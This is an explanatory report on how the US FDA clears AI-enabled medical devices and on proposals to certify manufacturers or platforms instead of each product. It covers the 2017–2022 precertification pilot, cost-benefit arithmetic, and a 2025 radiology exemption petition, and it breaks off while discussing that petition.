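# Certifying AI Manufacturers and Platforms Instead of Each Model

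## How medical AI is cleared today, and why regulators consider certifying more than the product

Regulators usually clear medical AI one product at a time, examining evidence about each product and permitting its sale for one stated use. Under manufacturer certification, if a regulator or an accredited body finds that a company's processes are good enough, the company's products get a lighter review. Platform certification applies the same idea to technology that several products share, such as a data pipeline or a foundation model (a large general model on which many products run, often made by another company).

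Regulators have tried these ideas most fully with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised devices that use AI since 1995, and from 2017 to 2022 it ran a pilot in certifying software makers. More recently, people have proposed certifying developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

### Classes, routes and waiting times

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside the FDA's authority, but it could come under that authority if it suggested a diagnosis. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives that example and describes the three classes into which the FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue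 depressors. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and includes most AI devices. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm.

Most Class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which the FDA clears the device, must match the predicate's. The technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker of a neural network that flags suspected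 strokes on head scans can therefore cite an older program that did the same job by other means. Clearance often involves no clinical trial, and because the finding is comparative, its worth depends partly on how good the evidence for the predicate was.

A device of low or moderate risk with no predicate takes the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new device type with its own requirements, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

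The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries as of its 4 September 2026 update, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices by searching for AI terms in the devices' public summaries. The best breakdown by route runs only to the end of 2025. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an AuntMinnie news report on a study by Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, says that 1,376 of 1,430 devices, or 96 percent, were 510(k) clearances. The other 54 devices over those thirty years went through the two more demanding routes. The annual number of devices rose from about two before 2015 to 331 in 2025, and three-quarters of the total are in radiology. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of June 2026, none of the listed devices appeared to use generative AI, the kind that produces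 text or images.

The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives review times for all 510(k)s, with or without AI. Submissions from fiscal year 2025 took 141 days on average to reach a decision. FDA reviewers had the file for about 76 of those days, and makers spent the other 66 or so answering questions. A fifth of the decisions came within 60 days, and a fifth took 237 days or longer. The average will probably rise a little, since 98 submissions from that year were still waiting at the end of June 2026. De Novo requests from the same year took 278 days, and the FDA granted 28 of the 50 it had decided.

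AI devices seem to wait about as long for clearance as other devices. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* gives a median of 142 days for 295 AI clearances in 2025, though the consultancy used AI to find the devices and may have missed some. The median for all 510(k)s is between 102 and 153 days, judging by the FDA's percentiles.

The latest figures are somewhat worse. MedTech Dive (2026), citing an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, reported that 510(k)s averaged about 156 days in the first half of 2026, roughly a week longer than the year before. Premarket approvals averaged nearly 599 days, though a few outliers raised that figure. MedTech Dive also reported that a draft agreement between the FDA and the industry would lower the goal for 510(k) decisions to 112 days by 2032, which is still more than three and a half months.

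### The rules for companies that already exist

Besides reviewing products, the FDA requires nearly every maker of finished devices to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products. American rules of this kind date from 1978. The current version, described in the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopts an international standard, ISO 13485:2016. It does not bind a firm that only supplies a general-purpose model to a device maker, and the device maker is responsible for what it buys.

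FDA inspectors check compliance and choose which manufacturers to visit based on risk. Since February 2026 they may also read internal audits, management reviews and supplier audits, which they could not do under the old rules. Access to supplier audits could matter for AI, because they are one of the few places where a manufacturer might record what it knows about another company's model.

None of this earns a company a lighter product review. Private auditors issue certificates of conformity with ISO 13485, but the FDA's FAQ *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) states that the agency neither requires nor issues them, and that it still inspects companies that hold one. A manufacturer with a spotless inspection record faces the same test of substantial equivalence as a newcomer. The United States therefore already checks device companies, but does so in addition to checking their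 devices. Under manufacturer certification, a good result for the company would shorten the review of its product.

### Product, platform and manufacturer

Whether that trade is a good one depends on what each kind of evidence can establish.

Product testing gives the most direct evidence about a product. The maker runs a particular version on a set of cases, checks the output against the right answers, and reports the errors. A reviewer learns how that version performed for its stated use on patients like those in the test, but much less about how it would perform in a hospital with different scanners, and nothing about next year's version. Clearance also doesn't usually establish that patients end up better off. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device on the FDA's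 list up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Such searches miss studies that don't name the device, and a device can be useful without a trial to prove it. Still, company certification should be compared with product clearance as it is now, which for most AI devices means a finding of equivalence on modest evidence.

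A platform assessment covers parts that several products share. An assessor can establish, for example, that a data pipeline rejects corrupted images or that a model behaves consistently on a fixed set of tests, and can document what the developer knows about the model's training data and weaknesses. Later reviewers don't have to repeat this work. But a sound component can still fail inside a product if the product feeds it unfamiliar images or treats its output as more conclusive than it is. The FDA took this view in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that device makers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model. The FDA paper also raises the idea of a voluntary file in which a model's developer could submit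 information to the FDA, for device makers to cite with permission. The file would reduce repeated work but would not certify anything.

An appraisal of the manufacturer covers the company's practices, including how it chooses test data, who can block a release, how quickly it investigates complaints, and whether it notices when a product gets worse. It is attractive because it is the only one of the three that bears directly on products and updates that don't exist yet. But it is also the least direct evidence about any one product or update. A careful company can build a stroke detector on a bad idea, and engineers under deadline can ignore excellent written procedures. Good processes should make good products more likely, but the size of that effect is an empirical question, and the case for lighter review depends heavily on the answer.

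A sensible scheme would keep product review but leave out the parts that the company or platform assessment has already covered.

### The case for looking beyond the product

The simplest argument is about speed. The Congressional Research Service describes American device law as judging a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires a new submission. A maker can have future changes authorised in advance under a predetermined change control plan, but only about a tenth of the AI clearances in Innolitics' count for 2025 included one. Suppose a maker finishes a significant update every three months. At 141 days a review, the next update will be ready well before the FDA has ruled on the last one. The maker can then let submissions pile up or save its improvements for one large release, which is harder to test and to diagnose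 when something goes wrong.

Generative AI strains the arrangement further. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that under the quality rules a design change triggers fresh verification after release, but a generative product may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any distinct modification. Without a distinct change to report, nothing triggers a new check. In practice the company has to watch for these shifts, so the quality of its monitoring becomes a regulatory question.

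The second complaint is repetition. Much of what a software maker submits concerns the company more than the device, such as how it tracks bugs, controls versions and tests for security holes. A maker with ten products describes the same procedures ten times, and ten sets of reviewers read them. In its pilot, the FDA tested whether a summary of a company appraisal could replace some of that paperwork. Reviewers' time is also scarce. According to Sandalow and colleagues, FDA staffing in September 2025 was nearly 15 percent below its 2023 level. The agency has since begun trying to hire more than 2,000 people. Sandalow and colleagues also report that some developers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation, while others word their claims to stay outside the FDA's authority, which leaves patients using products the agency has not reviewed.

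The strongest argument against the present system is that review delays safety repairs along with new features. While a fix waits for permission, hospitals keep using the version with the known fault. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which closed the pilot, says that developers can update software after release to respond quickly to malfunctions and injuries, but that current law is poorly suited to the speed of change that safety sometimes requires. Meanwhile, since 2022 Congress has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for fixing security flaws "in a reasonable time".

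These are good arguments, but the published figures give them only limited support. The average 510(k) takes 141 days, and nearly half of that time passes while the maker answers the FDA's questions. If the FDA asks because test results are missing, certifying the company will not supply them. Review also stops some products. The FDA accepted 3,867 submissions from fiscal year 2025 for review. It found 143 not equivalent, and another 386 were withdrawn or deleted, so roughly one in seven did not end in clearance. Many of those were probably harmless products with poor paperwork, but some presumably were not, and a lighter review would need another way to catch them.

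### What certification would save, and what it might cost

Suppose a full review of one product costs 100 units, 40 of which go toward examining matters that concern the whole company or its shared technology. Twenty reviews a year for one company would cost 2,000 units. If the regulator instead appraised the company once, for 300 units, and limited each review to the 60 units that concern the product itself, the year's total would be 300 + 20 × 60 = 1,500 units, a saving of a quarter.

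The advantage shrinks with fewer reviews. For *n* reviews, certification takes fewer resources when 300 + 60*n* is less than 100*n*, or when *n* is greater than 7.5, so it saves resources from the eighth review. In general, the break-even point is the resources needed for the appraisal divided by the saving on each review, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. If reviewers don't quite trust the appraisal and re-examine half of the shared material, the saving per review falls to 20 units and certification saves resources only from the sixteenth review. If the regulator uses another 100 units a year to monitor the certified company, as it surely should, the original break-even point moves to the eleventh review.

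Few companies file on that scale. In 2025 the busiest maker in Innolitics' count obtained ten AI clearances, and only nine makers obtained four or more. Of the 740 companies in the thirty-year record that AuntMinnie reported, 502 had a single AI device. Clearances understate the possible demand, because big imaging companies also file for devices without AI, one appraisal could last several years, and some makers must be holding back updates that they would submit if review were cheaper. Even so, manufacturer certification appears to benefit a small group of large firms, unless the price of an appraisal falls steeply for small ones. The benefits of a platform assessment could spread more evenly, since eight companies with one product each could share its cost.

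The largest omission from this calculation is harm. Let *p* be the chance that a reduced review passes a dangerous fault that a full review would have caught, and let *H* be the cost of that fault. The scheme saves 500 units over twenty reviews, or 25 per review, so its savings exceed the expected harm only while *p* × *H* is below 25. If a missed fault costs 10,000 units, as much as a hundred full reviews, *p* has to stay below 0.25 percent, or one extra missed fault in 400 reviews. A regulator would need about 1,200 reduced reviews with no extra missed fault to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 400, and at twenty reviews a year a single company would take sixty years to supply them.

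Under certification, one error can also affect many products. An appraiser who misjudges a company may let through weaknesses in all twenty of its products, while a reviewer who misjudges a single product lets through only that one. Later reviewers are also less likely to notice the weaknesses, because each reduced review skips the shared material.

The calculation also leaves out the harm that faster repairs prevent. For a company that mostly ships fixes to known faults, certification could be worthwhile at well below eight reviews a year. For one that mostly ships new functions, the extra risk may outweigh the saving. Because the balance depends on the kind of change, it helps to consider specific examples.

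### An example product and four updates

Later sections return to this invented example. A company sells software that checks adults' brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery, a kind of stroke that must be treated as quickly as possible. Its intended use is to alert a hospital's stroke team sooner to scans that need urgent attention. A radiologist still reads every scan as usual, so the software changes the order in which people look at scans but leaves the diagnosis to them.

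It has five components. The image intake receives each scan from the hospital's scanner, checks that the file is complete, and converts it to a standard format. A foundation model, which another company develops and supplies, turns the scan into a long list of numbers that summarises its contents. A classifier, which the maker trained on scans with known diagnoses, converts those numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of a blockage. The alert threshold is the score above which the software notifies the stroke team. The display shows the team the alert and the relevant part of the scan. The maker uses the same intake and foundation model in its other imaging products, so these two components form a platform.

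Over a year, four updates come along.

| Update | Who makes the change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the image intake | The maker | The code that opens image files, to close a hole that an attacker could use; the scans it passes on should be identical |
| New alert threshold | The maker | One number: a lower threshold catches more strokes and raises more false alarms |
| Retrained classifier | The maker | The scores themselves, after training on newer scans from more hospitals |
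| Replacement foundation model | The supplier | The numbers that the classifier receives, though the maker has altered nothing of its own |

The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effects. The security patch may run to hundreds of lines of code without changing any alerts, while the new threshold is a single number that determines which patients the stroke team hears about first. The retrained classifier may do better on average and still miss a stroke that the old one caught.

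Replacing the foundation model is the most awkward of the four, since the decision is made by a company that may never have dealt with the FDA. The supplier might announce the new version months ahead and keep the old one running, or it might switch without notice. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks what contract terms and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to such updates, Covington reports. Without such measures, a maker may not know that it has anything to submit.

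## Appraising the manufacturer: the FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA spent five years testing whether a favourable judgement of a company could replace part of the review of its products. It launched the Software Precertification pilot, known as Pre-Cert, in July 2017. The FDA (2017) argued in its announcement that the ordinary requirements could delay patients' access to important software, especially low-risk software. Nine companies joined, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, according to Healthcare Dive.

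The FDA never precertified anyone. Every product still went through ordinary review, and the agency said in its *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions* that it was not authorising any products through the programme. The pilot was testing a design, which the FDA had published in January 2019 as three documents with a shared title, *Software Precertification Program* (2019): a working model of the scheme, a test plan, and a regulatory framework for running it under existing law. The design covered software that does a medical job without being part of a machine such as a scanner or a pump.

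### The four steps of the design

Under the scheme, assessors would first conduct an "excellence appraisal", spending two to five days studying how a company develops and maintains its software. The company would choose which part of itself to submit, so a multinational could submit a single business unit. The assessors would judge that part on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and proactive culture. Clinical responsibility covers how the company tests its software clinically and explains it to users, and proactive culture covers whether it looks for problems instead of waiting for complaints.

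Principles like these are hard to observe directly, so the FDA listed twelve elements of a company's work where assessors could look for them.

| Element | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Leadership and organisational support | Who sets the direction and takes responsibility for safe performance |
| Transparency | What the company tells users and others about itself and its products |
| People | Whether it has suitable staff at every stage of a product's life |
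| Infrastructure and work environment | Equipment, networks, tools and premises |
| Risk management | How it tracks dangers from users, the software, the setting and attackers |
| Configuration management and change control | How it identifies the parts of its software and controls changes to them |
| Measurement, analysis and improvement | How it learns from the way products perform in use |
| Managing outsourced work and products | How it controls the effects of what it buys from others |
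| Requirements management | How it finds out and records what users need |
| Design and development | How it reviews designs and code at key stages |
| Verification and validation | How it shows that software meets its requirements and suits its intended use |
| Deployment and maintenance | Installation, training materials and later modifications |

For the stroke software described earlier, change control matters most for the three updates the maker carries out itself. The replacement foundation model comes from a supplier, so the assessors would learn most about it from how the maker manages outsourced products.

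A company that passed would receive one of two levels. Level 1 would let companies with good practices but a short track record sell certain lower-risk software without premarket review. Even a company that had never made a medical device could qualify. Level 2 would require a proven record and extend the exemption to certain moderate-risk software.

The next step was to decide whether a particular product needed review. The company would place its product on an international risk scale from Type I (lowest) to Type IV, and the FDA would check the result. The type depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is for. A blocked artery in the brain counts as critical, but only software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition is Type IV. The stroke software sorts scans without diagnosing anyone, so it would be Type III and would most likely have needed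 a review even if its maker held Level 2.

For products like that, the FDA planned a "streamlined review". The company would still submit evidence about the product itself, including its clinical data, validation results, specific hazards, security threats and instructions for use. A 510(k) would still need a comparison with a predicate. The company could leave out material that only showed it had a sound development process, because the assessors would already have examined that process. For example, the assessors would check the company's general plan for managing risk, and the product reviewer would check the product's specific hazards. The FDA expected reviews to become shorter, but thought their length would ultimately depend on the amount and complexity of the clinical data.

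After launch, the company would monitor the product's real-world performance under a plan agreed with the FDA, covering clinical results, how people used the product, and its accuracy, reliability and security. In one of the FDA's examples, a program checks medical images for disease and records both its own finding and the radiologist's. When radiologists start rejecting more of its findings, the company investigates, discovers a software defect and issues an update, after getting the FDA's permission if the change requires it. The FDA then sees the rate of rejections fall.

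Another example resembles the problem of the replacement foundation model. A company's software analyses signals from another firm's wearable sensor. Complaints rise, and the company finds that the sensor now takes readings at a different rate. It adjusts its algorithm, and the FDA warns other makers that use the same sensor. Under ordinary product review, the FDA would probably not connect those complaints so quickly.

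The FDA would mostly receive trends and summaries, perhaps every quarter, and it did not plan to publish individual companies' indicator reports. A company could face a new appraisal after a merger, a major reorganisation, a move into a new field of medicine, a recurring safety problem or a run of unsuccessful streamlined reviews.

### What the indicators can show

The assessors would check whether a company's written procedures worked, rather than audit compliance with them. They would do this using key performance indicators, the figures a company uses to track its own work. Each company would propose its own indicators. To judge change control, for instance, a company might count the bugs that return because of mistakes in managing software versions. If the count rises, its updates are probably introducing errors.

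The FDA collected indicators from the participants, a public workshop, public comments and published research. In its 2022 closing report, it sorted more than 250 indicators and metrics into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services, and security. Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. The services category includes how often the software is available and how quickly the company answers requests for help.

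In a rollback, a company withdraws a new version of its software and restores an earlier one. Suppose the maker of the stroke software sends its retrained classifier to 200 hospitals. Two days later it learns that the classifier misses blockages on scans from one brand of scanner, and it restores the old version. Indicators of the kind the FDA collected would record one rollback, the number of hospitals affected, the number that had received the correction, and how long alerts were unavailable during the switch. The company's log would also show whether a user or its own staff had found the fault.

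An assessor could learn a good deal from this, above all how quickly the company can undo a mistake. The number of rollbacks is harder to interpret. A company with none may test its releases thoroughly, or it may fail to notice when they go wrong. A regulator that rewarded low numbers might also discourage companies from withdrawing a bad version promptly.

Comparing companies is harder still. The FDA had so many indicators partly because companies used different words and formulas for much the same thing. Some of the formulas would also mislead anyone who used them to rank companies. The FDA's example of a "deployment failure rate" is the number of failed deployments in 30 days. A company that releases software daily could easily look worse on that measure than one that releases it twice a year, even if a much smaller share of its releases failed.

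The FDA found it more useful to ask what companies did with their figures. Some could show that they had followed their documented processes. Others could also show that they used indicators to monitor safety, and the most mature could give specific examples of an indicator leading them to improve a process or a device. Such examples are more convincing than a good score because they show that the company noticed a problem and acted on it.

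### Two tests of a shorter review

The FDA mainly wanted to find out whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together gave it as good a basis for a decision as an ordinary review. It tested this first on old submissions and then on new ones.

For the first test, finished by mid-2019, staff took software submissions that the FDA had already reviewed and extracted only the parts that belonged in a streamlined review. They added a mock summary of an excellence appraisal, which the Pre-Cert team had written from visits to participating companies and public comments rather than from a real appraisal. Experienced software reviewers then judged whether they could reach a decision from the reduced package.

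In its mid-year update, the FDA (2019) said that the reviewers generally thought they could reach a decision, and it concluded that the approach was feasible. In its closing report, however, the FDA wrote that high-level summaries "prompted more questions than they answered", particularly among reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. It now favoured either a bare statement that the company was precertified, which reviewers would accept without looking further, or a detailed report that they would study in depth.

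The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a reviewer can reach a decision and still have questions. But both remaining options have drawbacks. A reviewer who gets only a bare statement has to trust the appraisal completely, while one who gets a detailed report can check the appraisers' work but loses some of the time saving that justified the appraisal.

The second test used products that companies were about to submit. The FDA planned it as follows:

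1. FDA staff appraise a company that has volunteered.
2. The company files a complete submission in the ordinary way.
3. Staff hide parts of the submission and combine the rest with material from the appraisal to make a mock streamlined package.
4. An independent team of FDA reviewers decides whether the package contains enough to judge safety and effectiveness. If it doesn't, the team asks to see particular hidden parts.
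5. The FDA makes its official decision on the complete submission and compares the two reviews.

This design is sensible because it shows which information reviewers miss and puts no patient at risk, since the mock review isn't used to make any decisions. The plan allowed for both De Novo requests and 510(k)s, but in its closing report the FDA described the comparison as one with De Novo review.

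The results were inconclusive. The FDA reported in *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) that reviewers differed in which hidden material they needed to reach an outcome comparable to ordinary review, but that they did need the documents connecting a product's clinical evaluation and performance with its intended use. By 2022 the agency had concluded that De Novo submissions were not the best basis for the test.

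Neither the 2020 update nor the closing report shows how many submissions the FDA tested or how often the two reviews agreed. After the 2020 update, lawyers at the FDA Law Blog wrote in *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* that it was unclear how many companies, or what types, the FDA had included in the tests. In *U.S. FDA Update*, an otherwise upbeat presentation from September 2019, Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, acknowledged that the agency needed more appraisals before it could draw firm conclusions.

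Even with more cases, the tests probably would not have settled the question of safety. For its next round, the FDA planned to use submissions it had already authorised. These can show whether a shorter review passes good products, but not whether it catches bad ones. The standard for success was also weak. The FDA would consider its model confirmed once the framework stopped changing over several submissions, but a framework can stop changing without being accurate. If dangerous faults are as rare as in the earlier worked example, nine companies could not have supplied enough evidence.

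### What an appraisal could replace

The appraisals went more smoothly than the product tests. Each took three or four days and a team of at least five people, with expertise in software, clinical matters, premarket review, compliance and business operations. Each company therefore required at least 15 to 20 working days of FDA staff time, before counting preparation and follow-up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency tried collecting much of the evidence remotely and found this workable, though in-person visits went much deeper. If remote appraisal proved good enough for small companies, it would lower the cost of appraising them, which is the main argument against certifying them.

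FDA staff learned a lot about modern software development from these visits, including automated testing, continuous releases and detailed data on how products behave in use. They also found that tracking indicators over time was more informative than reviewing written procedures alone. But the FDA had chosen not to fix the criteria in advance, to avoid constraining the process too early, so the findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency concluded that it would have to define beforehand what an appraisal covers, use specially trained teams and collect the data in a standard form.

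Each of those remedies has drawbacks. Standard criteria make appraisals comparable, but the FDA found that companies develop software differently for good clinical and technical reasons. Criteria that are too rigid could favour large companies that already keep the right records, while criteria that are too loose could allow two companies with very different standards of work to receive the same certificate.

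The monitoring data had another gap, because measures of health benefit were harder to find, as the FDA said in 2020. Companies had plenty of figures on software performance and user experience, and many tracked how quickly they dealt with safety risks. The maker of the stroke software, for example, could easily report how often the program was running and how quickly alerts went out. To find out whether patients recovered better, it would need their later medical records, which hospitals hold. A company could therefore score well on most indicators even if its product did patients little good.

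The FDA concluded that information about a company's development processes could be used for several of its devices. Its most important finding, however, was that an appraisal was not enough to replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This wording allows for a few exceptions, but the FDA did not identify any. It also said that it needed more work before it could identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. In the working model, by contrast, precertified companies would have sold some low-risk products, and in some cases moderate-risk ones, without premarket review.

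This fits the example of the four updates to the stroke software. An appraisal could give a reviewer good reason to believe that the company retests its product properly after a security patch. But the reviewer would need results from the new version to tell whether the retrained classifier catches as many strokes as the old one, or whether the lower alert threshold produces more false alarms than a stroke team can handle. The FDA therefore suggested that a future scheme could appraise companies making devices of any risk level, and then focus the remaining reviews on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other matters that reviewers can assess only by examining the product.

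The case for lighter review depends on how reliably well-run companies make better products, which the pilot assumed but did not measure. In the test plan, the FDA had said that a strong correlation between excellence in a company and excellence in its individual products would support using appraisals as evidence. The closing report contains no such correlation and instead lists the link between rigorous processes and safe, effective software as one of the "fundamental premises" of the FDA's work.

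### Why existing law got in the way

The FDA limited the pilot to nine participants because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act generally requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects identical information from ten or more people or organisations. The limit let the FDA avoid that process but left it with few companies and products to study.

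A harder problem was that device law sets requirements for each device and has no category for a trusted company. The FDA argued that a company could supply some of the required information during its appraisal, before it sought clearance for a device. The agency would keep the appraisal records in a device master file, a confidential file that later submissions can cite. A company seeking clearance would then send only what was missing and certify that it still followed the appraised procedures. Together, the file and the shorter submission would contain everything the law required.

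The FDA chose to put this into practice through the De Novo route, which let it write special controls, the requirements that come with a new device type. It hoped these controls could include parts of the appraisal or duties to collect data after launch. If the controls adequately addressed the risks of a modification, the company could make the change without another review. For other significant changes, the company could file a shorter "Pre-Cert 510(k)".

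But special controls apply to every device of a given type, whoever makes it. Suppose the stroke software had been the first of its kind, and the FDA had required its maker to submit performance data every quarter. A competitor that later used the software as its predicate would have had to meet the same requirement, even if it had never joined the pilot and got no lighter review in return. The FDA therefore could not confine the experiment to the companies that had volunteered.

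The De Novo route also gave the pilot few cases, because very few AI devices come through it and most updates to existing products would never use it. The pilot was therefore poorly suited to studying frequent updates, which were one of the main reasons for running it.

Finally, the FDA could not require participants to provide anything beyond what was already legally required. They volunteered a good deal of information, but in different forms, and the agency struggled to build a consistent method from it. Companies that volunteer for an appraisal are also likely to be better run than average, and they can hold back their least flattering figures, which are the ones a permanent scheme would most need.

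### The dispute over the FDA's authority

Outsiders questioned the scheme's legal basis well before the FDA gave it up. In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, sent the agency a 12-page letter with at least 50 questions, according to a press excerpt published by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Elizabeth Warren, Colleagues Pen Critical Letter"*. They asked which laws allowed the pilot and how the FDA would pay for the programme without the usual company fees. According to MedTech Dive, they also asked whether the FDA would need new powers to precertify companies outside a pilot, and objected to its emphasis on using development standards and data from after launch to shorten or eliminate premarket review.

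An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency remained committed to oversight that would keep digital health products safe and effective. The FDA sent the senators a detailed reply in June 2019. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2019) published the reply in *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight*, along with a second letter in which the three senators said they still doubted that the scheme would protect the public or that the FDA had the authority to run the pilot.

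Industry was divided too. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reports wide interest in the scheme, but also that at least one medical technology group thought the FDA should need approval from Congress before launching it. The FDA answered that it was designing the programme to fit within its existing powers. In Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program*, Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, described the proposal as an exchange in which companies would get faster approvals and the FDA would get more authority over them. He cautioned that companies should understand what they were agreeing to, though he did not say the exchange was necessarily wrong.

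Thompson's point is easy to overlook because people often describe certification as deregulation. Under Pre-Cert, a company would have had to open its internal records to the FDA and regularly supply performance data for as long as it wanted to keep its status. For a company with one stable product, these requirements could easily have meant more regulation than a single 510(k).

The FDA maintained that it could run the pilot under existing law. The tests put no unreviewed product on the market, because ordinary review decided every application. But three months after the senators' first letter, the FDA acknowledged in the working model that the full scheme "may require additional statutory authority", and by 2022 it had concluded that the approach was not practical under its current powers. The critics were therefore largely right about the FDA's authority to run a permanent programme, and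 the finding on clinical and cybersecurity review gave some support to their concern about safety.

### Waiting for Congress

When it closed the pilot, the FDA asked for an optional new legal route alongside the existing ones. The agency's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page says that a new approach "would require a legislative change". The obstacles suggest that such a law would have to let the FDA set conditions for certified companies without binding their competitors, demand comparable performance data from the certified companies, and count an appraisal towards the evidence for more than one product.

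Congress had evidently not provided this by early 2026. On 17 February, Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee, released a report on reforming the FDA (Ripon Advance, *Cassidy releases HELP Committee's FDA reform recommendations*). According to NOTUS's *Bill Cassidy Releases His Own Plan to Overhaul the FDA*, Cassidy wrote that for software used as or in medical devices, the FDA "has struggled to develop a framework within current authorities". The FDA had said much the same more than three years earlier.

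The Senate HELP Committee's report *Patients and Families First* is a starting point for legislation, and the committee says it plans a bipartisan reform process. In its general principles for AI, the committee calls on the FDA to concentrate on the most serious risks, clarify what it expects and which of its offices are responsible, and recruit more experts. The committee also suggests that pilot programmes could provide experience for later policy. These steps could make product review more predictable, but they would not by themselves let the FDA accept an appraisal of a company in place of part of that review.

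The committee criticised the "reviewer lottery" that companies said they face, in which important questions depend on the approach of a few individuals at the FDA. Pre-Cert's masked reviews suggest a similar problem, since reviewers differed over which missing documents they needed. Appraising manufacturers would not remove that variation, and might add to it if some reviewers trusted the appraisers more than others did. As a remedy, the FDA proposed using structured data and common decision tools. These could help with ordinary product reviews whether or not Congress authorises precertification.

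## Whether one clearance vouches for a company's next product

In the precertification pilot, a team of FDA staff took three or four days to appraise one company. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading medical scans, petitioned the FDA to identify trustworthy manufacturers much more quickly, by checking whether it had already cleared one of their products. A company with one clearance could then sell other, similar products without a 510(k). The FDA published the petition on 29 December 2025 and denied it by letter on 1 April 2026.

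### The terms of the petition

The petition covered four types of radiology software, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025).

| Type of software | What it does | Earlier clearance that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places on a scan that may be abnormal | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Diagnosis | Assesses how suspicious a possible cancer looks | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
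| Combined detection and diagnosis | Does both | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Triage | Alerts staff to scans that need urgent attention | Triage only |

The petition grouped the first three types because the FDA's special controls for them are largely the same, as Liz Carey reports in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The stroke software in the running example is triage software, so its maker would not have needed a 510(k) for a new program that flags collapsed lungs, but would still have needed one for a program that diagnoses cancer. The exemption would have covered updates as well as new uses, according to Innolitics (2026), so the maker could also have released its retrained classifier without a 510(k).

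In return, the company would have accepted new duties, which the American College of Radiology (2026) summarised in its comment to the FDA. The company would have had to write and follow a plan for monitoring the product after launch, let hospitals export the AI's results, and put the instructions for use inside the software. It could have sold the product only to sites that trained their staff on it, and the main users would have had to be qualified to read the scans unaided. The company would still have been subject to the existing special controls, inspections and quality system rules, and would still have had to report injuries and malfunctions.

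The law lets the FDA exempt a type of Class II device if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. If the agency fails to answer a petition within 180 days, the exemption takes effect by default. The FDA generally weighs four factors:

1. whether this type of device has a significant history of misleading claims or of risks inherent in the device;
2. whether it is well established what makes such a device safe and effective;
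3. whether users would readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or, failing that, whether such changes would add little risk of injury, misdiagnosis or ineffective treatment;
4. whether changes are unlikely to move the device into another class.

All four concern the type of device, not its maker. Harrison.ai used the company's record to limit the exemption so that it would be safe enough to grant.

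### The case for granting it

Harrison.ai's main argument was about access. Its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* describes software that checks a scan for more than 100 findings at once, much as a radiologist would, and says such tools are already routine in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. In the United States, the company had won eight clearances since 2022, covering 12 findings or uses. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that Quibim, another vendor, told the FDA that the present system pushes companies to seek clearance for one finding at a time. An American hospital may therefore own a tool that can detect a collapsed lung but not a tumour on the same scan.

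The cost of clearance grows with the number of findings. Makers of detection and diagnosis software must show that it improves radiologists' performance. The FDA commonly recommends a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists read many scans with and without the software. The regulations don't prescribe that method, as the American College of Radiology pointed out, so an exempt company could have chosen a cheaper one. Lunit, a vendor that supported the petition, argued that for experienced makers, repeating the 510(k) for each minor update or new type of lesion adds considerable cost and delay but little safety.

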